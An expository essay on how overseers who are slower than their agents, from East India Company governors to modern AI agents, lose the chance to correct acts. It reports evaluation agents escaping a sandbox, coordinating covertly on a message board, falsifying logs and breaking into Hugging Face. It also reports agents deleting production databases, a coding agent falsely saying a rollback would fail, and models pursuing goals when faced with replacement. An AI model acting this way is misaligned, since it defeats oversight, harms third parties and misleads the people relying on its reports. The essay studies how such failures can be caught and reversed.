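# Oversight slower than the agent, from sailing-ship empires to machine-speed AI

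## What is the problem of an overseer who is slower than the agent?

An overseer is slower than an agent when the agent can act many times before the overseer's response to the first act arrives. European governments, and later trading companies, worked under this condition from about 1500 until the long-distance telegraph began to reach their colonies in the 1860s and 1870s. They sent governors, merchants and soldiers to Asia, Africa and the Americas, and letters took months by sea in each direction. People who use AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, now face a similar gap on a much shorter timescale, because the software can take many steps while a person is still reading about the first.

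In economists' terms, a *principal* is the person or body that someone else acts for, and is responsible for directing the work. An *agent* is whoever or whatever acts for the principal, such as a colonial governor, a company's trader or an AI system.

### Differing aims, unequal information, and delay

Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the usual definition of the relationship in 1976. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it, a principal engages an agent by contract to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. When their interests or information differ, the principal spends money on monitoring and the agent spends something on giving assurances. Some loss remains because the agent still makes some decisions differently than the principal would have.

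Employees of the English East India Company, the London trading corporation that came to rule much of India, traded for the Company but also ran their own businesses with the help of Company resources, as Hejeebu (2005) describes in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*. Their aims could therefore differ from the Company's.

Unequal information can mean that an agent conceals something before the principal hires it (hidden information), or does something afterwards that the principal cannot see (hidden action). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of hidden action, in which an employer cannot see how hard a gold miner works. A good result brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage, which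 in this example is zero, the miner gains nothing by effort and slacks, so the employer can expect 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500, or $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 for a good result and nothing for a poor one, which is just enough to make effort worthwhile, the expected profit rises to 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433. The employer still cannot see the miner work, but paying by result makes up for that.

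*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a principal can be in trouble even when the agent wants exactly what she wants. The agent can still do something she would have forbidden, because the two know different things. If they had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish agent serve her.

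The mine example so far ignores delay. Suppose that news from the mine takes a year to reach the employer, and that the miner sinks a new shaft every week. The bonus still more or less works as an incentive, since the miner is eventually paid. But if the first shaft was in the wrong place, perhaps on a neighbour's land, the employer finds out about fifty shafts later, and the miner will have dug still more before the order to stop arrives. Delay therefore makes the principal's knowledge out of date and the correction late, even if the agent is honest and reports everything.

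Hill argues in *The Agency Problem of Empire* that the severity of an agency problem depends mainly on how hard it is to observe the agent. In Hill's account, a principal can easily correct conduct she sees at once, and the problem grows the longer conduct can go unnoticed. Hill sets aside simple error because principals make mistakes too. That seems too narrow for the study of delay, because a correction that arrives a year late is just as late for an honest mistake as for a theft.

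### The East India Company and its governors

The Company had several layers of principals. Its shareholders, known as Proprietors, numbered 2,163 in 1800, according to Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*. Stock worth £1,000 gave a Proprietor one vote, and £10,000 or more gave four, the maximum. The Proprietors elected 24 Directors, who formed the Court of Directors and managed the Company from East India House in the City of London. Six Directors stepped down each year and could stand again the year after. The sitting Directors circulated a list of recommended names, which almost always won, so in practice some thirty men held these posts for life. The Court met at least once a week and left most of the detail to committees. From 1784, a government body called the Board of Control also had to approve what the Court wrote to India.

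In India the Company ruled through a Governor-General and Council at Calcutta and a Governor and Council each at Madras and Bombay. This arrangement had its own principals and agents. When the Bombay government wanted to depose the Rajah of Sattara, an Indian prince, its official at the Rajah's court reported first, and the Governor and each member of Council wrote an opinion. Calcutta then gave the final orders within India, though London could still reverse them.

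That account comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who spent his working life drafting the Company's letters to India. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in 1852, reprinted in his *Writings on India* (1990), Mill gave one reason for thinking well of the system: "the whole Government of India is carried on in writing". Officers in India reported every order and every act, with reasons, and sent the original correspondence home. Historians have also put writing at the centre. Bowen (2009) observes in *Methods* that dispatches, the official letters between London and its governments overseas, were the basis of working relationships across that distance.

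### One dispatch, there and back

In the early nineteenth century, the Governor and Council of Bombay might act and then send a letter to London by ship explaining what they had done and why. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* gives an average of 117 days for the passage from London to Bombay round the Cape of Good Hope. If the homeward passage took about as long, the letter would have reached London about four months after it left Bombay.

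Once a letter reached London, answering it took longer than the voyage had. Philips traces the steps. The Court of Directors read the letter, and the Secretary passed it to the office of the Examiner of Indian Correspondence, which prepared the replies. The staff there made an abstract, sent copies to the Directors, and collected every paper that might be useful. The Examiner or an assistant then wrote an answer, usually paragraph by paragraph, and the Company's Chairman and Deputy Chairman checked it against the collected papers. An unofficial copy went to the Board of Control, where the staff revised it and the President discussed it with the two Chairmen. The official draft then went through the committee in charge of correspondence, the full Court, and the Board again. If the Court objected to the Board's changes, the two bodies exchanged letters. At least thirteen Directors had to sign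 the final reply.

Collecting the papers and preparing the unofficial draft rarely took less than six months, and the Board usually kept that draft for another three or four. The order then had to travel out by ship, and the Bombay government needed more time to carry it out.

The *review cycle* is the time from the agent's act until the principal's response to it takes effect, and it is the sum of all these stages:

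review cycle = report + voyage home + reading + decision + voyage out + effect

With the figures above, two voyages of 117 days each and nine or ten months at the two offices in London add up to about a year and a half. That leaves out the writing of the original letter, the official round of the draft, and any time the letter spent waiting its turn. More than half of the total was spent in the London offices, so ships twice as fast would have shortened the cycle by less than a quarter.

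A governor who had to ask before every important act would therefore have stood idle for a year and a half at a time, even during a war or a famine. The Court of Directors conceded in an 1829 letter to the Board, which Philips prints, that apart from general policy and cases about individuals, its instructions could rarely reach India before the time for acting on them had passed. Events there followed one another quickly, the Court wrote, and even people on the spot seldom foresaw them, so much had to be left to the discretion of the governments in India. Mill told the Lords that in emergencies such as war, the Governor-General acted and London gave its opinion afterwards.

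Mill thought London still had some power. He argued that earlier dispatches had already discussed the general principle behind almost every measure that came up in India, so a governor could usually tell whether the Directors would approve. That may well be right for taxation or the courts, where an argument could run for years, but it is less convincing for a sudden war. Both the Court and Mill were also defending an arrangement in which they had a stake, as the Lords were taking evidence on how well the Company had governed.

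### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of its output into action. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate four things: the model, the surrounding software (the "harness"), the environment in which the actions take effect, and the person or institution that grants the authority to act. The separation is useful because the four can vary independently. Someone can give a poor model permission to do everything and a brilliant one no permissions at all, which leaves it unable to change anything.

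A model acts on the world through *tool calls*. In each call, the model produces, in a fixed format, the name of an operation, such as sending an email, and the details it needs, such as the address and text. The harness passes the request to a service, which can check who is asking, carry out the operation, log it and return a result. The model receives that result as new input and produces the next call. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it, and no step requires a person.

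*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small one in its office, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. The agent found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. A later version with better models and tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the loss built up through many small acts, most of them too minor for a manager to call a meeting about.

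Unequal information, one of the two parts of the principal-agent problem, plainly carries over to software. An agent may take its next step because of a supplier's web page that the principal never sees. Rauba and colleagues add that the principal usually does not see the model's working, and that a model typically composes its explanation for a decision afterwards.

Whether an agent's aims differ from its overseer's is more contested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and that trouble arises because people cannot write down everything they want, so an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly closes them unresolved. LaCroix agrees that the agent has no inherent values. Rauba and colleagues disagree, and point to experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them, in some cases after learning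 that they were about to be replaced. The replacement experiments were simulations with the conflict built in, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. The dispute matters less than one might expect for an overseer who arrives late, because the ticket has already been closed whichever view is right.

### Where the human stands

A person can oversee such a system from three positions.

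The most cautious approach is for a person to approve each step. The agent shows what it is about to do and waits for an answer, so it can take only one action per review cycle. This gives up most of the agent's speed and wears people out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking yes and stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as the chains of actions grow longer and more complex.

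A person can instead watch the agent as it runs and interrupt it if necessary, but the agent keeps acting while the watcher reads. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the intermediate actions come faster than users can meaningfully review them. Even an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one among hundreds that matters.

The person can instead read the result when the work is over, as the Court of Directors did. They can then take as long as necessary, but nobody has checked the work while it was under way.

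Moving a person from one position to another changes both what they can see and when they can see it. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the calls that follow. In practice people mix the positions, and they also do a lot before the agent starts. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave instructions, set limits and drafted plans with their agents, and they also watched the agents run and corrected the output.

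### Four difficulties

Most acts have a *reversal window*, a period in which the principal can still undo them with no more effort or loss than she is willing to accept. If that window closes before the review cycle ends, the response comes too late to undo the act. For software, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists such ordinary examples as emails to outsiders, payments, changes to a working database and new code on a live system. If an agent asks for approval only after such an act, the person gets what Zhu and Cai call "notification rather than control".

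The overseer also depends on the agent for news. Mill admired the completeness of the Company's records, but the people under review wrote them. AI agents also write much of the record of their own work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which such reports concealed failures. To check these accounts, a principal needs an *independent channel*, a source that the agent neither writes nor controls, but this channel can be as slow as the official one. Hill quotes Sydney Smith Bell, a judge in the Cape Colony, who complained in 1859 that colonists' grievances took months to reach the government and as many more to get an answer.

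A different problem arises when the unauthorised act turns out well. The government in London learns from a single letter that a governor has exceeded his orders and gained a new province. It must then accept this *accomplished fact* or go to the trouble of undoing it. Accepting it after the event is called *ratification*, and it suggests to every other governor that he can disobey orders if the result is good. Hill remarks that the British Empire often promoted men whose insubordination had succeeded.

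A principal who cannot be present when the agent acts has to exert control before or after the action. *Pre-authorization* means setting rules or technical limits on what the agent may do without asking. These are in force when the agent acts, but whoever draws them up has to foresee the situation. *After-the-fact review* deals with what actually happened and can lead to reward, correction or punishment, but only after a full review cycle. The two can overlap. In their 1829 letter, the Directors defended their late verdicts on past conduct as rules for the future guidance of their servants abroad.

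## How many acts fit into one review cycle, then and now?

How much a wait of a year and a half matters depends on how often the agent acts in the meantime. A governor who faced one important decision every two years could have asked London about each, but one who faced a decision every week would have made more than seventy before the answer to the first arrived.

The *speed ratio* puts this into one number:

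speed ratio = length of the review cycle ÷ time the agent needs for one consequential act

The measure here is the number of consequential acts that fit into one review cycle. If it is 1 or less, the principal can respond to each act before the next one.

A workable rule for these ratios is to count an act only if the principal would have wanted to decide it herself. Including routine acts, such as a governor answering dinner invitations or an AI agent opening files and listing the contents of folders, would make any busy agent look out of control. Two people applying the rule to the same records would probably get different totals, so the ratios below are rough.

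### Sail, steam and cable

We can only guess how often a governor took such a decision. One a week is probably too many for a quiet year and too few for a war, but it makes the arithmetic easy to redo with a different rate.

Historians know more about how long the letters travelled. Under sail, mail between Britain and India took four to six months each way, according to *A double-edged sword* (Headrick, 2010), a history of communications in British India. Adding the nine or ten months in the London offices gives a cycle of 17 to 22 months. A governor who acted weekly would have acted about 75 to 95 times in that period.

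In 1830 the steamer *Hugh Lindsay* went from Bombay to Suez in 31 days, and its letters reached London 28 days later. By the late 1850s the journey from Bombay to London took four to six weeks, and Headrick writes that a correspondent could expect an answer in less than six months. If the London offices still worked at the pace Philips describes for the years before 1834, a governor would have waited about a year, with two or three months for travel and nine or ten for office work. That is long enough for roughly 50 weekly acts. Steam would then have cut travel time by about three quarters but the review cycle by only about two fifths.

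The Marquess of Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, complained to the Directors in 1852 that the progress of great public measures in India was "often discouragingly slow", even when everyone favoured them. His long list of causes included distance, the number of officials and boards, and requests from England for further information. Dalhousie was an impatient reformer and had reason to exaggerate. But regular steamers had been running for years by then, so the offices were probably the slow part.

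Each request for information from London also added a round trip to India, which took eight to twelve months under sail and two or three by steam. Faster ships therefore helped most with complicated cases, which prompted more requests.

From 1865 a telegraph line across the Ottoman Empire carried messages to India, but the average message took more than six days because so many operators had to relay it. A cable laid in 1870 cut this to six hours when it worked. That December a customer complained in a letter to The Times, *The Post Office and the Telegraphs*, that a message to Calcutta would take five or six days because the line had broken between Lisbon and Gibraltar.

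Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, calculated that dispatch times worldwide had already fallen to about a third of their 1820 level by 1860. On most routes, this saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards.

If the London offices had still taken nine or ten months to reply, the cable would have cut the old review cycle by about half. But people sent telegrams to get quick answers, and a minister who replied within a week would have brought the ratio down to about 1. The ratio does not show whether London then controlled its governors any better.

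### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products to test the models' full capabilities. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Many of the agents looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face held material that would help.

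OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that gives many of the times to the minute. The trouble began well before July. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some of them had found a way around the limits on their internet access. An internal team noticed both at around that time, but the report mentions no action that followed.

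On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package store and it went down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand the implications of the agents communicating. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

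Hugging Face later reconstructed the agents' campaign from its logs. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's online summary of that work, puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The agents spent part of that time preparing. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems, which the agents entered on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands on one data-processing server there, they gained administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

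When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the evaluation runs.

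On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had taken them. The software developer Simon Willison names this as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), because it is how OpenAI learned that the intrusion came from its own agents.

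### Counting the acts

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from those four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The rate was about twice that on the busiest day, 11 July.

Many agents produced these numbers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their own logs. The recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. The Company also had several agents, since Calcutta, Madras and Bombay could all act at once, so the ratio for its whole Indian government would be higher than the ratio for one governor.

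According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere". One of its engineers added that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked only for a simulation. The failures still mattered collectively, because the agents found a path that worked by trying many that did not. But no principal would have wanted to decide on each attempt.

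OpenAI's report lists key technical events, which can serve as a rough count of consequential acts. The list has 37 entries for the agents' actions between 8 and 13 July, or about one every three and a half hours. Eight more describe events on 19 July, all between the alert and when staff began stopping the runs. So 45 listed events fit into the cycle of nearly twelve days that began when the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI chose the entries to explain the incident, and some cover many acts, so the number of consequential acts may well be higher.

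| Principal and channel | In transit, both ways | Noticing, reading and deciding | Consequential acts per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, by sail | 8–12 months | 9–10 months | 75–95 |
| Company, by steamship and overland mail | 2–3 months | 9–10 months | about 50 |
| London, by the 1870 cable, with the old office routine | 12 hours | 9–10 months | about 40 |
| London, by the 1870 cable, with a reply in a week | 12 hours | 1 week | about 1 |
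| OpenAI, 8–19 July 2026 | close to nothing | nearly 12 days | 45 |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026, from alert to first stop | close to nothing | 5½ hours | 8 |

The first four rows assume one consequential act a week.

The number of consequential acts per review cycle is surprisingly similar for OpenAI in July 2026 and the Company in the age of sail. From 8 to 13 July, the agents acted about fifty times as often as the imagined governor, but OpenAI responded about fifty times faster than London, so the two differences roughly cancel. The match is partly luck, since a governor who acted once a month would fit only about 20 acts into a review cycle. Still, it is a reason not to read too much into the figure of 17,600.

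The ratio also gives every consequential act the same weight. A governor-general's decision to go to war counts as one act, though it could outweigh everything on OpenAI's list. A principal with a ratio of 2 can therefore be worse off than one with a ratio of 80.

The consequential acts are also much easier to pick out afterwards. OpenAI's list exists because investigators spent weeks reconstructing what happened. Someone watching the attack live would have had to find those few dozen events among thousands of failed attempts.

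### Transmission, attention or judgment?

In the sailing-ship empires, travel made up about half of the delay. At OpenAI, an alert could cross the company in seconds, so the delay there must have come from something other than travel.

The events of May most resemble a slow letter. One team had seen agents using the message board and getting onto the internet, but about six weeks later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board. Headrick notes that news of the Indian Rebellion of 1857 took forty days to reach London. Forty days also passed between 26 May and 5 July 2026, when OpenAI first took the package store offline, and it did so because the store had crashed.

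The June alert did reach people who could have acted on it. They traced it to the right evaluation and decided to let the run continue, so here the failure was in their judgment. That decision may have looked reasonable at the time, because an evaluation that has agents attack software will trigger security alarms even when everything goes to plan. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. Staff had closed the holes they knew of, but by then they also knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system that was not part of their task.

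From 8 to 19 July the problem was mostly a lack of attention. The report records no alert at OpenAI in that period, and Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. OpenAI has since extended its use of monitors that read the models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is an easier claim to make about an incident the company has already studied in detail. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, which nobody did in June.

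Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because it might have been another round of repairs like the one on 5 and 6 July, which held the agents back for about two days.

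OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying activity. If the teams that receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June, who looked for a reason to stop and found none, would have needed a reason to continue. The two limits add up to an hour. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, about 160 recorded actions fit into an hour. At the pace of 19 July, one or two of the events on OpenAI's list do, so the new rule would bring the speed ratio close to 1 if staff follow it.

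Hugging Face made similar changes. It used AI to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days, and it revised its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Long tasks and fast actions

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a common measure of AI progress that also comes in units of time and is easy to mistake for speed. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts how often an agent succeeds at tasks of a given length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

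*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), METR's latest update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would be ten times longer in a year.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026),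 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of this shows how quickly an agent acts. METR warns that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. On the tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, where a person would write and correct it in stages. An agent that worked three times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in nine hours, but it might take fifty actions or five thousand. A more capable agent could have a lower speed ratio than a less capable one if it took fewer steps to reach the same result.

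The horizon also matters to a slow overseer because it affects how often someone has to check on the agent. An agent that can manage only a few minutes' work soon gets stuck, and somebody has to look at it. One that can finish a day's work doesn't prompt that check, so it can complete more acts before the next review. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board the longer they could work on a task.

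## Which acts can no longer be undone when the overseer hears of them?

A principal can correct an act only if the review cycle is shorter than the reversal window. If the cycle takes a year and the act becomes permanent after six months, an order from London will arrive too late to reverse it.

### How the window closes

Some acts cannot be undone even moments later, such as burning the only copy of a document. Often, though, an act gradually becomes harder to undo as other people start to rely on its result.

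Suppose a governor annexes some land without permission. Handing it back on the first day would cost £10,000, mostly for moving troops. Every month twenty families settle there, and each would need £50 in compensation if it had to leave, so the bill grows by £1,000 a month. If London will pay at most £20,000, then:

reversal window = (£20,000 − £10,000) ÷ £1,000 a month = 10 months

With sailing ships and a review cycle of about 18 months, the bill would have reached £28,000 by the time the order to withdraw took effect. With steamships and a cycle of about a year, it would have been £22,000, which is still too much.

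There may be less time to undo a settlement if settlers attract more settlers. If the total bill starts at £1,000 and doubles every three months, it passes £20,000 after about 13 months. A government willing to pay twice as much would gain only three more months, the same as it would gain by sending its order three months sooner.

### Two annexations

In May 1835, during a war with the Xhosa on the eastern frontier of the Cape Colony, Governor Sir Benjamin D'Urban annexed about 7,000 square miles of Xhosa land and named it Queen Adelaide Province. Lord Glenelg, the minister for the colonies, objected in a dispatch that December. The British gave up the province at the end of 1836 under pressure from the imperial government (Lester 1998, *Settlers, the State and Colonial Power*).

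In February 1843, General Charles Napier defeated the Amirs who ruled Sindh, on the lower Indus. The Governor-General of India, Lord Ellenborough, annexed most of their country the next month. The East India Company's Directors condemned the conquest within the year. William Gladstone, who joined the British cabinet that spring, later wrote that the ministers had also disapproved but thought giving Sindh back would do more harm than keeping it. Sindh remained under British rule until 1947.

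London judged Sindh more quickly. Queen Adelaide Province was returned about 19 months after its annexation, whereas by 1843 steamers and the overland route brought letters from Bombay in less than two months. London reversed only the annexation it reviewed more slowly, so the outcome must have depended on how hard each one was to undo.

The most important difference was probably whether there was still someone to give the land back to. The Xhosa chiefs of Queen Adelaide Province still lived there among their people, so Andries Stockenström, whom London had appointed lieutenant-governor of the colony's eastern districts, could make treaties with them. Napier had taken the Amirs prisoner, and the British exiled them to India. London would have had to restore defeated princes whose army and government no longer existed.

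This also affected what would happen when the troops left. Lancaster (1980) argues in *A Reappraisal of the Governorship of Sir Benjamin D'Urban* that D'Urban's order in the province could last only as long as a firm military presence did. Removing the garrison was therefore enough to end British rule there, and it saved money. Withdrawing the garrison from Sindh would have left the country with no obvious government.

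Both men had made promises to allies. D'Urban accepted the Mfengu, a landless people who had settled among the Xhosa, as British subjects on 3 May 1835, according to South African History Online's *Sir Benjamin D'Urban accepts the Mfengu as British subjects*. London could honour this promise without retaining the province, and the settlement of December 1836 gave the Mfengu land nearby. In Sindh, one prince, Ali Murad of Khairpur, had sided with the British and kept his lands. Restoring his relatives to power would have left him surrounded by people he had helped to overthrow.

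Money explains less than one might expect about why London gave up Queen Adelaide Province but kept Sindh. Queen Adelaide Province brought in almost nothing, and D'Urban's plan to settle white farmers among the Xhosa had mostly not been carried out, so there were few people to compensate. Napier promised that Sindh would pay for itself, but for years it cost the Indian treasury more than it yielded. Prestige also gave London reasons to keep what it had won.

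Even at the Cape, the reversal was only partial. D'Urban's forces had killed Hintsa, the Xhosa king, in the month of the annexation, and destroyed villages, crops and stores of food. The British returned the land, but annexed the region again in 1847.

### What prevents a reversal

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a software engineering paper, sets three conditions for undoing an act exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. Neither annexation met these conditions.

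Destruction breaks the first condition when there is no copy. Glenelg's dispatch could not bring back the crops that D'Urban's troops had destroyed seven months before. An AI agent that deletes a company's only database does the same kind of damage, but people can easily copy data beforehand, unlike crops.

Restoring a copy of the earlier state doesn't undo a disclosure. In 1772 Benjamin Franklin, who helped run the Crown's postal service in North America, sent private letters by Governor Thomas Hutchinson of Massachusetts to Boston, on condition that nobody copy them. The Massachusetts assembly had them printed the next year. The Crown dismissed Franklin, but by then Boston had read the letters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, 17% of which leaked secrets such as passwords. The owner of a leaked password can cancel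 it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but nobody can cancel a leaked medical record.

When an agent transfers something to a third party, the principal can get it back only with that party's consent or by force. Henry Hardinge, the Governor-General of India, sold Kashmir to Gulab Singh, the ruler of Jammu, in 1846. A later government that regretted the sale would have had to buy Kashmir back or fight for it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI agent that ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a games console and also ordered live fish, and a supplier might refuse to take the fish back.

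A commitment can bind the principal even if nothing has changed hands. D'Urban's promise to the Mfengu outlasted his province. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. A chatbot is simpler than an agent, but an agent that answers thousands of customers can make the same promise thousands of times before anyone at the company reads it.

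Harm to people is the hardest to reverse, because compensation does not undo it. No order from London could bring back Hintsa. In October 2023, a self-driving car run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over.

Many of the tools that people give to agents can do things that are hard or impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common standard for connecting models to software. Of these, 333 leave nothing to undo, mostly because they only read information. They put 115 of the other 203, or 57%, in the class that is hardest to reverse. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, about half stayed the same and nearly all the others changed to a class that is harder to undo.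 The labels do not show how often agents use the tools in the hardest class.

### Agents that deleted the data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin got the data back anyway, but he might have lost it for good if he had believed the agent.

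The next well-documented case involved Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure by comparing it with a list of what exists. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata, the owner of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, describes using it from a new computer on 26 February 2026. He had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He asked his agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old list. The agent unpacked the archive and wrote that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be cleaner. He thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. But Terraform's list now described the real platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of homework and projects along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, found a copy that he could not see and restored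 it 24 hours after the deletion. He was watching the agent and could have stopped it in time, but he misunderstood what it was about to do.

In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post for the hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent had found an access key on the user's machine that opened the whole account, and that Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere.

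Later cases did not all end as well:

- In July 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports.
- In September an agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.
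- In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season. The backup had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes.
- In November the law professor William Baude lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he asked Claude to renumber some pages. The file service Dropbox still had the earlier versions, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

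Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) observe in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Baude's notes survived in the same way. The surviving copy mattered more than the speed of the deletion. Nobody would have stepped in if the PocketOS deletion had taken nine minutes instead of nine seconds, and the company got its data back because a copy still existed a day later.

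These stories became known because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents delete things. Larger collections don't show this either. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of 547 incidents with coding agents, but that is a share of reported failures, not of all the work agents did.

### Making acts easier to undo

A principal who cannot shorten the review cycle may be able to lengthen the reversal window instead. In a *staged commit*, the agent prepares its changes separately, and they take effect only when someone approves the whole set. Railway's dashboard, for example, shows users how the new settings differ from the old ones before they apply the changes. Reviewers can reject a change at this stage without having to undo anything, but the agent has to wait for the review.

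*Delayed execution* lets the agent keep working while its order waits. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its interface for programs, which the PocketOS agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. This gives an overseer two days to reverse a deletion, which is enough midweek. But if an agent orders a deletion at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

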